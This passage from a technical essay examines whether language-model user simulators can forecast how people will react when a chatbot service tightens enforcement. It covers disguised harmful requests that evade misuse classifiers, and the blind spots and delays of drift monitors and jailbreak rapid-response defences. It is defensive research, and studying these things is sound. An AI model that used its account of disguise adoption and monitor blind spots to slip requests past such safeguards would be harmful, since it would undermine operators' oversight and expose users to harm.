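On average, the language models' errors were 1.07 times those of the regressions for answers, but 2.10 times for effects. Two methods can therefore reproduce answers about equally well and still imply very different effects. The result doesn't show that a regression could predict the effect of an untried policy, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions separately to real data from every condition, including the interventions, and a forecaster wouldn't have data from the interventions.

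Li and Ji also chose two prompting strategies using only people who had received no intervention, much as a developer must choose a simulator before the new policy exists. The most realistic strategy gave the model real answers from six similar people. It reduced the error in predicting people's answers for all three models, but increased the error in predicting the interventions' effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Errors in predicted effects increased even though the examples for people in an intervention group came from others who had received the same intervention.

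The other strategy told the model to infer a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting the answers. It reduced the error on effects in 8 of 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. But its results on realism were mixed, so a developer who judged prompts by realism alone could easily have rejected it.

Across countries, realism and accuracy on effects were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, because an average of only about 80 people per country and condition was too few to measure a real effect precisely. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments with 20,785 participants in total.

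The errors were largest for action, the outcome most like what an operator wants to predict. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 in the real data, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in an intervention, the model's predictions for belief generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions for action followed no consistent pattern. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer behaviour from attitudes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt about values raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effects.

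All three models were small or old, and Li and Ji did no fine-tuning, so current models may do better. They also cite studies in which language models predicted the direction and ranking of experimental effects but exaggerated their size. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) found that unadjusted model outputs instead understated effects, recovering only 39% of the human effect on an archive of experiments by the news site Upworthy. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with models of the same individuals. Asking participants to write about gratitude or a lack of control influenced both groups in similar ways, but only the people showed the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar, better one more popular. A general correction for simulated effects therefore seems unlikely to work.

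### When a new condition changes the simulated person

A simulator may get effects wrong because it changes who the user is. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun et al., 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may write as a serious athlete, because serious athletes are more likely to have that conversation. If the coach speaks in general terms, the model may write as somebody less active. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coaches or from the differences between the two simulated men.

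Let L be the attributes that the developer specifies, such as age and sex, and X the full person, including everything left unsaid. In a real experiment with random assignment, the average outcome under condition a is

Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | L).

The mix of people, P(X | L), is the same in every condition. A language model instead infers the missing attributes from everything in its prompt, including the condition, so the simulated average is

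Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] · P(X = x | A = a, L).

Because the mix now depends on A, the simulated effect contains an error that Lin and colleagues call selection bias. They show that the true effect equals the simulated effect minus this bias, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose a chatbot has persistent users, who try again after 60% of blocks, and casual users, who try again after 10%, whatever the policy. If 40% of users are persistent, the overall retry rate is 30%. If the language model writes as a persistent user 60% of the time after seeing many blocks in a conversation, the simulated retry rate rises to 40%, even though the policy doesn't change how real users behave.

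People who are still trying after three blocks probably are unusually persistent, so the model's inference that they are may describe existing logs well. But that inference is wrong when the developer wants to know how the same person would react to a stricter service. If casual users would leave a stricter service, the population model should include that separately. Otherwise, the simulator may count the change in users twice.

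To detect such changes, Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the condition shouldn't affect. Reading a statement about immigration can't change a person's race, for example. After presenting the condition, the researchers asked the simulated user each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that one answer couldn't influence another. For answers Z, the measure of drift is

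TV = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|.

The measure is the total variation distance between the answers under the two conditions. Small samples inflate it even when there is no drift. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers and no drift, the distance would average about 0.10 with 30 trials per condition and about 0.25 with five. Running the same condition twice would show how much of the measured distance is noise.

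Lin and colleagues tested six language models in three settings. In one, simulated survey respondents read one of two statements about immigration before saying how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, simulated users discussed a book or a film with a chatbot instructed to be positive or negative about it. The personas initially specified only age and sex. Most models showed substantial drift, but two of the smaller, older ones showed very little in the film setting. The researchers suggest that stronger models may drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from context.

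Their remedy is to specify more of the person in advance:

1. Run both conditions and measure the drift.
2. Ask the simulated users in both conditions for further attributes, such as their religion or where they get their news.
3. For each persona, choose one of the resulting sets of answers at random and add it to the description used in both conditions.
4. Repeat until the drift falls below a chosen limit or the computing budget runs out.

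This steadily reduced drift in the survey. Results were less consistent in the conversations, where GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved. Some models drifted more when the researchers added general attributes such as income and education, and less when they added attributes closely related to the question. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled.

None of this proves that the final effects were right, because Lin and colleagues didn't compare them with effects on real people. Some of the negative controls are also doubtful. They included questions about race and citizenship, but also about how much priority the government should give to other issues, and a statement about immigration could change a real person's answers to those. Gemini 3 Flash, the only proprietary model, was tested with just 10 personas and five trials for each.

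For a misuse simulator, negative controls can include the user's occupation, their original reason for asking and how often they had used the service before. If simulated users claim more hacking experience when they face strict enforcement, the simulator has changed the population. Specifying users' skill and persistence in advance may prevent this, but the share of users at each level should come from real data where possible. If the language model invents these attributes, the two groups may match each other without resembling the service's users.

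### How simulated users react to disagreement

The pushback that Huang measured in WildChat is closer to how a chatbot user responds to being blocked. Among users who replied, the table gives the percentage who pushed back after the chatbot had challenged their position and the percentage who did so after it had endorsed their position. The figures for real users vary slightly because each simulator has its own set of matched conversations.

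| Simulator | Real users: challenge / endorsement | Simulated users: challenge / endorsement | D, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5 / 8.2 | 27.1 / 27.1 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7 / 7.9 | 33.8 / 25.6 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4 / 9.4 | 50.0 / 33.0 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2 / 9.4 | 43.4 / 23.6 | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2 / 9.4 | 13.5 / 7.1 | −5 |

Real users pushed back much more after a challenge than after an endorsement, but GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often after both, giving a D of −12 points (95% interval −17 to −8). Sonnet 5.5 pushed back more than twice as often as real users, yet its increase after a challenge was only 5 points too large. As a ratio, though, its increase was too small. It pushed back only 1.5 times as often after a challenge as after an endorsement, compared with 2.3 times for real users. Results for the Claude models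 are less certain because they had only about 100 conversations per condition.

Luna's responses depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that a judge model had labeled false, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

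Huang then showed Luna real replies from similar conversations with the same kind of chatbot response. Luna's overall rate of pushback fell to about 24%, closer to real users' rate, but it still pushed back almost equally after challenges (24.0%) and endorsements (23.5%). Randomly chosen real replies worked about as well. As in Li and Ji's experiment, real examples made the simulator more realistic without improving its response to a change.

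Huang's instruction to use only knowledge that the user had shown restored the missing effect. On the conversations in this test, the difference between challenges and endorsements became 12 points, compared with 10 for real users. But the instruction also told Luna to react to whether the chatbot agreed, which Luna had previously ignored, so the improvement may show only that Luna follows instructions. Similarly, a developer who tells simulated users to try harder when enforcement is strict will probably see them do so, but the size of the reaction will depend on the prompt.

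Language models assigned the study's labels, including those for pushback, and nobody checked them against human labels made under the same rules. One alternative judge gave a D of +2 points on 100 conversations. D also depends on how pushback is defined, because Luna often answered a challenge by saying that the chatbot had misunderstood its request. Counting all such replies as pushback changes D from −12 to +3. Huang estimates that about half of them are disguised insistence, and counting 30% to 50% of them as pushback gives a D between −8 and −5.

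The conversations weren't randomly assigned to challenges and endorsements either, so the difference in the real conversations may partly reflect which users get challenged. A perfect predictor of the next message would still reproduce that difference, and Luna apparently didn't. But a simulator that did reproduce it might still fail to predict what would happen if the chatbot challenged more people.

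### Evidence of similar reactions

Some simulated reactions match real ones, even when the simulation gets the absolute level wrong. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant, based on their background and stated values, in new conversations with the same chatbots. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in the same overall order as the real ones, and the two groups' estimated preferences had a correlation of 0.98. Since switching chatbots is a change in conditions, this is evidence that a simulator can predict an average effect, though four chatbots are too few for a demanding test.

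The simulated participants also preferred longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, about as strongly as people did. But the simulator predicted individual preferences poorly. It identified the participant's favourite chatbot in 32.3% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. By comparison, Kirk and colleagues found that people's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of trials.

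The order in which the chatbots were listed also affected the simulator's rankings, though it should have been irrelevant. The simulator ranked the chatbot listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%, whereas people showed only a slight preference for the last position. Always listing two policies in the same order in the prompt could bias a comparison between them in the same way, so the developer should randomise the order.

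Kirk and colleagues also scored messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and estimated how much a more sycophantic chatbot reply raised the score of the user's next message. The slope was 0.057 for both people and simulated users, so the simulation matched the size of the reaction, even though simulated users were far more sycophantic overall (3.41 compared with 1.18).

Only some of the slopes in the study were similar, although Huang cites it as having found similar slopes. When a chatbot tried to build a personal relationship, real users responded in kind, with a slope of 0.074, while the simulated slope was −0.016 and not clearly different from zero. The chatbots also reacted differently to the two groups, becoming more sycophantic after a sycophantic message from a person, but less so after one from a simulated user. In a long conversation, a simulator can therefore give the wrong result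 even if it reacts correctly to each chatbot reply, because the replies it receives may differ from those a person would get.

### Reactions to a block or a new rule

These results suggest how a misuse simulator might go wrong, but none concern people trying to get harmful requests past a classifier. A simulator like Luna might object mainly to blocks it judges to be mistakes. It would then try again too often after a false alarm and too rarely after a correct block, which would make the classifier's miss rate look too low. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers changed strategy more often than real ones and used less accusatory language. If simulated misusers did the same, they might produce too many new disguises and too few angry repetitions of the original request.

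The closest existing work, *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2025), describes COSMOS, a simulator of moderation on a social network where 30 simulated users write posts and comments. COSMOS runs each conversation once without moderation and once with it. In the moderated version, a user who writes something toxic may receive a warning, which COSMOS then includes in the prompt for that user's later messages.

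Warnings tailored to the user, with no prescribed tone, reduced total toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of five runs and had no effect in the fifth. A standard warning had a smaller and less consistent effect. Banning users after their second violation reduced toxicity by about half, but also removed 45% of all posts and comments. The reduction from bans is partly a result of the simulation's design, because banned users stop posting. Real users might open new accounts or learn to avoid detection.

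Fidone and colleagues checked realism only in the unmoderated version of the simulation. They compared its toxicity with that of real Reddit comments and chose the prompt that gave the closest match. Li and Ji's results show that a prompt chosen this way can give worse estimates of effects. Fidone and colleagues recommend that future work compare simulated and real responses to moderation.

Other social media simulators have similar gaps. *MOSAIC* (2025) compares several approaches to moderation, and its human study checks whether 204 simulated users engage with posts the way the people they represent do. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), researchers check existing simulations by testing whether they reproduce known social patterns or the way real users' attitudes change over time. These checks can catch many faults, but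 they don't compare real and simulated reactions to the same moderation policy.

No study found so far compares how simulated and real users react to a block or a new rule, although one may exist. There is research on how real users react. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on the effects of bans on real platforms, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues of how chatbot guardrails affect users' perceptions and preferences. A developer could simulate the conditions of such studies and compare the simulated effects with the published ones, provided the language model hasn't already learned the published results.

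### Designing a direct test

The operator of the invented chatbot service could start with its own records. As enforcement rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the disguised share rose from 5% to 15%. Suppose the developer lets a language model decide whether each simulated user disguises a request, and the model chooses to disguise 15% of requests at both enforcement levels. The simulator then matches the most recent data exactly, but its D is −10 points. This check takes little work, but things other than enforcement may have changed between the two periods.

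An experiment with random assignment would separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of time. One possible design has six steps:

1. Select accounts that sent at least one harmful request before the experiment. Selecting them by whether the service blocks them during the experiment would make the groups differ, because stricter enforcement blocks more people.
2. Randomly keep half the accounts at e = 0.3 and move the others to e = 0.5 for four weeks. Tightening enforcement avoids deliberately letting more harmful requests through, but the operator should still watch for false alarms and offer appeals.
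3. Decide in advance what to measure, such as the share of accounts that send a disguised request and the share that stop using the service.
4. Before looking at the results, simulate the same accounts under both conditions, using only records from before the experiment. Simulated users should learn about enforcement as real ones do, from blocked messages and any public notice.
5. Have reviewers who don't know the condition, or whether a message is real, label samples from both groups of accounts and both simulations. Ask the simulated users negative control questions in separate branches.
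6. Calculate D for each outcome, with a margin of error, and compare the simulator with a no-change forecast, for which Δ_sim is zero.

If the share of real accounts sending disguised requests rose from 15% to 25%, with 2,000 accounts in each group, the margin of error on that increase would be about 2.5 points. The simulation adds its own sampling error, which more runs can reduce. A simulated increase of 9 points would be consistent with the real one, while an increase of 2 points would clearly be too small. The developer should also calculate D separately for different languages and types of request where there is enough data, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the combined figure.

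If the simulated increase is consistently too small, the real results can help correct it. Persson describes how to calibrate a language model's outputs using human outcomes, which closed the gap in the Upworthy data. One requirement is surrogacy, which means roughly that once we know the model's output, knowing the condition doesn't help us predict the human outcome. Persson provides a test that can show that this assumption is false. He also recommends averaging several outputs for each simulated person. If the chatbot experiment found a real increase of 10 points and a simulated increase of 4, that would suggest multiplying simulated effects by 2.5. Using the same factor at e = 0.9 would be another extrapolation, because the experiment gives no evidence that the ratio stays constant.

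The experiment would also miss some of the ways users adapt together. If people in the strict group post new disguises on a forum, people in the other group can use them too, so the experiment would underestimate the effect of enforcement. And 2,000 accounts under stricter enforcement may not create enough demand for anyone to publish ready-made disguises, whereas applying the policy to the whole service might. Assigning whole regions instead of individual accounts would capture more of this shared adaptation, but the operator would need many regions to distinguish the policy's effect from local differences.

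## Reporting the result and updating it after release

For enforcement of 0.9, the simulator of the invented chatbot service gives a miss rate of either 19.1% or 30.7%, depending on the curve, and nobody can tell in advance which curve is right. The operator can still use this result, but it supports some claims better than others.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

The easiest claim to prove is that the classifier has a particular weakness. One message is enough if it breaks the policy, a real user could plausibly send it, and the classifier lets it through. The simulator doesn't have to produce such messages as often as real users would, so even a poor simulator can find real weaknesses.

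Claiming that one classifier is better than another takes more evidence. The developer should set both to the same false alarm rate, since otherwise one could miss less just by flagging more. The developer should then show that the same classifier misses less in every plausible scenario. This is often possible even when neither miss rate is known, because many of the simulator's errors affect both classifiers and partly cancel when the two are compared.

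Some evidence from robotics suggests that a simulation can rank systems correctly even when its absolute scores are wrong. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compares two robot control policies in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average, yet the simulation picked the better policy in eight of the nine. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, and the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. In *DREAM* (2026), simulation ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, although simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. In *Ready from Day 1* (2026), a companion to the inventory study, forecasting methods also kept their order when their absolute errors changed.

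These studies compare only two to four candidates each, and none involves people trying to defeat the system. The X-ray study by Stammel and colleagues is less encouraging, because it found no sign that simulating a change of scanner could identify the best of several classifiers.

A developer can claim that the miss rate will stay under a limit only if the rate is under that limit in every plausible scenario, even after adding the margin for sampling error.

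The hardest claim to support is that the miss rate will be a given number. It requires successful backtests on changes about as large as the planned one, with margins of error that turned out to be wide enough to include the real results. Adjusting the simulator to match past data can't replace these backtests. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) studies randomised comparisons of two versions of a product and finds that simulated effects were systematically larger than real ones. Its proposed correction compares simulated and real activity from before the experiment, when everyone had the same version. That can correct the level of activity, but data from before a change can't show how large its effect should be.

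### Choosing between two classifiers

Suppose the operator will accept a miss rate of at most 25% and can choose between two classifiers with the same false alarm rate. Classifier A is the one from the example so far. Classifier B misses more plain requests but fewer disguised ones. As before, s is the share of harmful requests that are disguised.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on plain requests | 2% | 4% |
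| Miss rate on disguised requests | 40% | 25% |
| Overall miss rate | 0.02 + 0.38s | 0.04 + 0.21s |
| At the latest measured share, s = 0.15 | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| At e = 0.9 on the line, s = 0.45 | 19.1% | 13.5% |
| At e = 0.9 on the curve, s = 0.756 | 30.7% | 19.9% |
| Share s at which it reaches 25% | 0.605 | 1 |

Classifier A passes if the line is right and fails if the curve is right, so the developer can't honestly report a pass or a fail. The break-even value is more useful. A stays within the limit as long as users disguise no more than about 60% of harmful requests. Policy staff can discuss whether users are likely to stay below that share without knowing anything about curves, and the operator can check whether they do after release. If the curve is right, the disguised share s reaches 0.605 at an enforcement level of about 0.78, so A would be acceptable under a somewhat milder policy.

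B has the lower miss rate when 0.04 + 0.21s < 0.02 + 0.38s, which is when s is above about 0.12. Under the cost model, s can't fall as enforcement rises, so it should be at least 0.15 at e = 0.9, and B has the lower miss rate over that whole range. The ranking is more reliable than either miss rate estimate because the difference between the classifiers depends less on s. Moving from the line to the curve adds 11.6 points to A's miss rate but only 5.2 points to the gap between A and B, which already favours B.

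This comparison assumes that users disguise the same share of requests whichever classifier they face. In the cost model, a classifier that blocks more disguised requests makes disguises less worthwhile, which would help B further. But B can do better even if users disguise more requests when facing it. If s is 0.45 under A, B still does better unless s exceeds 0.72 under B.

### Varying the miss rates as well

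The miss rates on disguised requests are also assumptions about the future, because people who start disguising requests in March 2027 may use tricks that the test set doesn't contain. Write d_A and d_B for the two classifiers' miss rates on disguised requests. B is better when

d_A − d_B > 0.02(1 − s)/s.

The right-hand side is 2.4 points on the line and 0.6 on the curve, while the measured difference is 15 points, so a trick that hurts both classifiers equally doesn't change their ranking.

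A new ready-made disguise that works mainly on B could put A ahead. Suppose B misses 60% of requests that use the disguise, A misses 40% of them, and the old miss rates apply to all other disguised requests. B then loses its lead once the new disguise accounts for more than about 36% of disguised requests on the line, or 41% on the curve. One popular forum post might spread the disguise that widely. The existing strategies may happen to be ones B handles well, so the developer should ask red-team testers to attack B specifically before choosing it.

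B's position relative to the limit is less secure than its ranking. The table shows B's overall miss rate if it misses more disguised requests than expected.

| B's miss rate on disguised requests | Overall, on the line | Overall, on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.5% | 19.9% |
| 30% | 15.7% | 23.7% |
| 40% | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| 50% | 24.7% | 38.8% |

On the curve, B fails if it misses more than about 32% of disguised requests, and sampling error alone could hide such a failure. If the 25% comes from 40 strategies with ten versions each, correlated as in the earlier example, the margin of error is about 8 points, and B's overall miss rate on the curve could be as high as 26%. With about 60 strategies, the upper end would be just below the limit.

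The operator can reasonably choose B over A, but shouldn't yet promise that B's miss rate will stay below 25%. A cautious operator would test more strategies and raise enforcement to 0.5 before going to 0.9. At 0.5, the operator could see whether the line or the curve fits better, and B's predicted miss rate is at most 10.3%.

### A template for the report

A report on a simulated test should show which assumptions the verdict depends on. For the invented service, it might contain the following.

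| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Enforcement of 0.9 from March 2027, with 12% political messages and 1% prevalence |
| Component table | The source of every component, with the reaction to being blocked marked as the main unknown |
| Fitting ranges | Enforcement from 0.1 to 0.3; messages from April to September 2026 |
| Label checks | People labelled 400 random messages that A had passed; removing harmless ones lowered A's miss rate on disguised requests from 46% to 40%. The same check for B |
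| Backtest | From enforcement of 0.2 to 0.3: forecast 7.7%, actual 7.7% ± 0.8 points, no-change forecast 5.8% |
| Verdict and sensitivity | B beats A if s is above 0.12. A reaches the limit at s = 0.605. B reaches it on the curve if it misses 32% of disguised requests |
| What would overturn it | A common disguise that B misses much more often than A, or a measured miss rate for B above 32% on disguised requests while s is near 0.76 |

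The last row is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful. The staff who run the service can use it to see what to look for, and by filling it in, the developer commits in advance to what would count as being wrong.

### Measuring the assumptions after release

After release, the operator should first measure the quantities that the simulator assumed, beginning with s, because the overall miss rate alone wouldn't show which assumption had failed. If s matches the forecast but the miss rate is higher than forecast, the simulated disguises were probably too easy to catch. If the miss rates on plain and disguised requests match the forecast but s doesn't, the model of how many users adapt is wrong.

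The sample has to include messages that the classifier passed. Suppose the operator deploys B and the true value of s is 0.45. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, B flags 528 plain ones and about 338 disguised ones, so disguised requests make up only 39% of those flagged. A disguise that B never catches wouldn't appear among the flagged requests.

A random sample of all traffic avoids this bias, and it doesn't need to be huge. At 1% prevalence, 4,000 messages contain about 40 harmful requests. The margin of error on s is then about 15 percentage points if its true value is 0.45 and 13 if it is 0.756, which is just enough to show which side of A's break-even value s is on.

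In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in retail. If a shop sells everything it ordered, its records don't show whether a larger order would also have sold. A simulator updated only from those records can miss a change in demand for as long as the shop keeps ordering the same amount. The researchers find that a randomised experiment on some of the shops can be worth its cost when the ordinary data can't reveal a change, or when conditions keep changing faster than the simulator is updated. If nothing has changed, collecting more data doesn't improve on the policy the simulator already recommends.

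A chatbot operator has one advantage, because reviewers can read the messages the classifier passed. But those messages don't show how users would react to a stricter policy, so the operator would still have to test one on some users.

The operator can then put the measured values into the formula for the overall miss rate and forecast again, much as Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues corrected their inventory forecasts with early data. Because disguises may still be spreading, the operator should also refit the adoption equation as new measurements arrive.

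The developer then retrains the classifier. Piet and colleagues showed that this can be done weekly. Each new version has its own miss rates, so the developer has to rerun the simulated test on messages kept out of the training data.

### Monitoring by type of harm

An operator can't have people label large samples every day, so it also needs automatic warnings. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai et al., 2026) proposes several monitors for a toxic-comment classifier. Each compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch, and retraining starts if any monitor passes its threshold.

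They tested the monitors on two shifts in the input data. In the first, a classifier trained on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset was run on comments from 2017. In the second, a classifier trained on one collection of toxic comments was run on DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech collected to be difficult for classifiers.

| Monitor | Needs labels? | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
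| Distance between the texts overall | No | 0.078, no alarm | 0.280, no alarm |
| Share of attacks on people's identity | Yes | +3.3 points, alarm | Not available |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | No | +0.007, no alarm | +0.219, alarm |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001, no alarm | +0.141, alarm |
| Share flagged as toxic | No | −0.1 points, no alarm | +16.5 points, alarm |
| Missed toxic comments as a share of all comments | Yes | +1.2 points, alarm | +13.1 points, alarm |

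Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring overall text drift isn't enough, and the Civil Comments results support this. But only monitors that used human labels raised an alarm there, and a live service gets those labels late or not at all. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) likewise reports that standard label-free monitors gave no reliable alarm while a classifier became substantially worse. The overall text monitor raised no alarm partly because its threshold was 0.30, which even the move to a different dataset didn't reach. Because both experiments involve a shift, they don't show how often the monitors would raise a false alarm on unchanged traffic.

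After an alarm, Xin and colleagues retrained the classifier on 800 recent examples chosen for difficulty. The target mix was 35% toxic comments with low scores, 25% identity attacks likely to be missed, 25% harmless comments with high scores and 15% uncertain cases. The share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. However, the reported accuracy on DynaHate implies that the share of harmless comments flagged also rose, from about 63% to 71%, so part of the gain there came from flagging more comments overall.

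The reported figures make it hard to judge whether retraining on difficult examples worked better than retraining on 800 random ones, balanced between toxic and harmless comments. On both datasets, the classifier retrained on random examples appears to catch fewer toxic comments but also miss fewer, which is impossible if both classifiers were tested on the same comments. For Civil Comments, the figures imply that half of the test comments were toxic in one case and a third in the other, though the paper describes the test sets as the same.

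The general approach still suits a misuse classifier. The operator can track the disguised share, each language and each type of harm separately, using small labelled samples where necessary. The operator can also use the simulated test to set the alarm levels, which Xin and colleagues describe as operating choices. For classifier A, a natural alarm level is somewhat below s = 0.605, to leave time to react.

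### When reviewers can't read every flag

On services where people confirm each flag, the operator may have to set the threshold according to the number of reviewers instead of choosing it freely. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) examined this constraint in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using 540,000 labelled tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

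No threshold on any classifier they tested gave both few false flags and few misses. But the scores were good at ranking, with about half of hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. The researchers therefore simulated a service in which moderators read the highest-ranked tweets until they run out of time. The share of tweets they can read is

(moderators × hours per day × tweets per hour) / (reviewers per tweet × tweets per day).

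This share determines the threshold. If each moderator works eight hours a day and reviews 100 tweets an hour, and each tweet needs three reviewers, each moderator adds about 267 tweets to the daily total. At the staffing levels Twitter reported, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets in six languages. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper that used the same day of tweets, found that reviewing 1% of tweets would catch only 20–40% of hate in most languages, and that catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10%.

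Ranking tweets by likely exposure as well as by score makes review more manageable. Two thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hate would cost 7.9% of Twitter's revenue across all eight languages, or 2.6% with one reviewer per tweet instead of three, under staffing assumptions they consider conservative. However, the simulation ranks tweets partly by the same ten-minute engagement that it then counts as prevented. A real service would have to act before that engagement occurs, so it would probably do worse.

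Having too few reviewers can keep the invented chatbot service from achieving its simulated miss rate. Suppose it receives a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a person has to confirm every flag. A reviewer who reads 800 messages a day can confirm at most 800 violations. To keep its miss rate below 25%, the service has to catch more than 7,500 violations a day, which takes at least ten reviewers even if every flag is correct. With five reviewers, it misses at least 60% of violations, whichever classifier it uses.

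Prevalence also affects the miss rate in this situation. If an election doubles the number of violations, the same five reviewers miss at least 80% of them, even though the classifier works as before. The developer should therefore simulate the review queue along with the classifier and report the miss rate at the threshold where the staff can review everything that is flagged. *QUEST* (2021) describes a queue simulator that compares thresholds across markets and review queues.

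### Relying on monitoring instead of simulation

Because a simulation rests on so many uncertain assumptions, an operator might prefer to skip it, watch real traffic and retrain quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024), from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, argues for this approach to jailbreaks. Developers would detect new attacks and adapt after seeing a few examples, rather than try to build a system that resists every possible attack. They wouldn't have to question whether the attacks are realistic or guess how many users will adopt them.

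This approach still uses some generated data. *Rapid Response* turns a few observed jailbreaks into many similar ones for the defence to learn from. The strongest defence was the one that improved most as the researchers put more resources into generating these examples. But the examples stay close to attacks people have already used, so they need much less extrapolation than a forecast for e = 0.9.

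The main objection to monitoring is that it detects an attack only after some of it has succeeded. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give an idea of the delay. They trained small models to estimate, from a classifier's internal state, how likely each of its decisions was to be wrong, and used those estimates to raise an alarm without new labels. They simulated ten campaigns, each with a type of harm the small models had not been trained on, and slowly increased that harm's share of traffic from zero to 30%.

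The monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs, but in the median run it did so only after the campaign reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 of the campaign's messages would have arrived, and the classifier would have wrongly passed between 10% and 41% of them, depending on the campaign. On unchanged traffic, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs. A standard test on the classifier's scores also detected every campaign, at 13.4% of traffic, and raised no false alarms. For a service where harmful messages make up 1% of traffic or less, either alarm could come far too late.

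Sandoval and Topcu also explain that an operator can't rely on the number of blocked messages, because harmful messages that the classifier misses don't change it. In a further test, they ran five sequences of campaigns and updated the monitor after each campaign. Two of the sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels any messages, so the operator can't tell whether the campaign was harmless. Routinely labelling a random sample of passed messages would help, though it finds rare harms slowly.

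Repair also takes time and labels. After an alarm, updating the small models restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 human or machine labels. This rose to 87 cases when the researchers used as many labels as their data could supply. If updating still fails, the last resort is to retrain the classifier itself, which the researchers tried in one such case.

How much this delay matters depends on the harm. If the operator deploys classifier A, the curve is accurate, and 10,000 harmful requests arrive each day, a two-week delay would mean about 8,000 more misses than the 25% limit allows. For insults, an operator might accept that and save the cost of a simulator. For requests about biological weapons, a single miss could be too many, so the operator has a much stronger reason to look for weaknesses before release, even with a simulator that can't predict how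 often users will exploit them.
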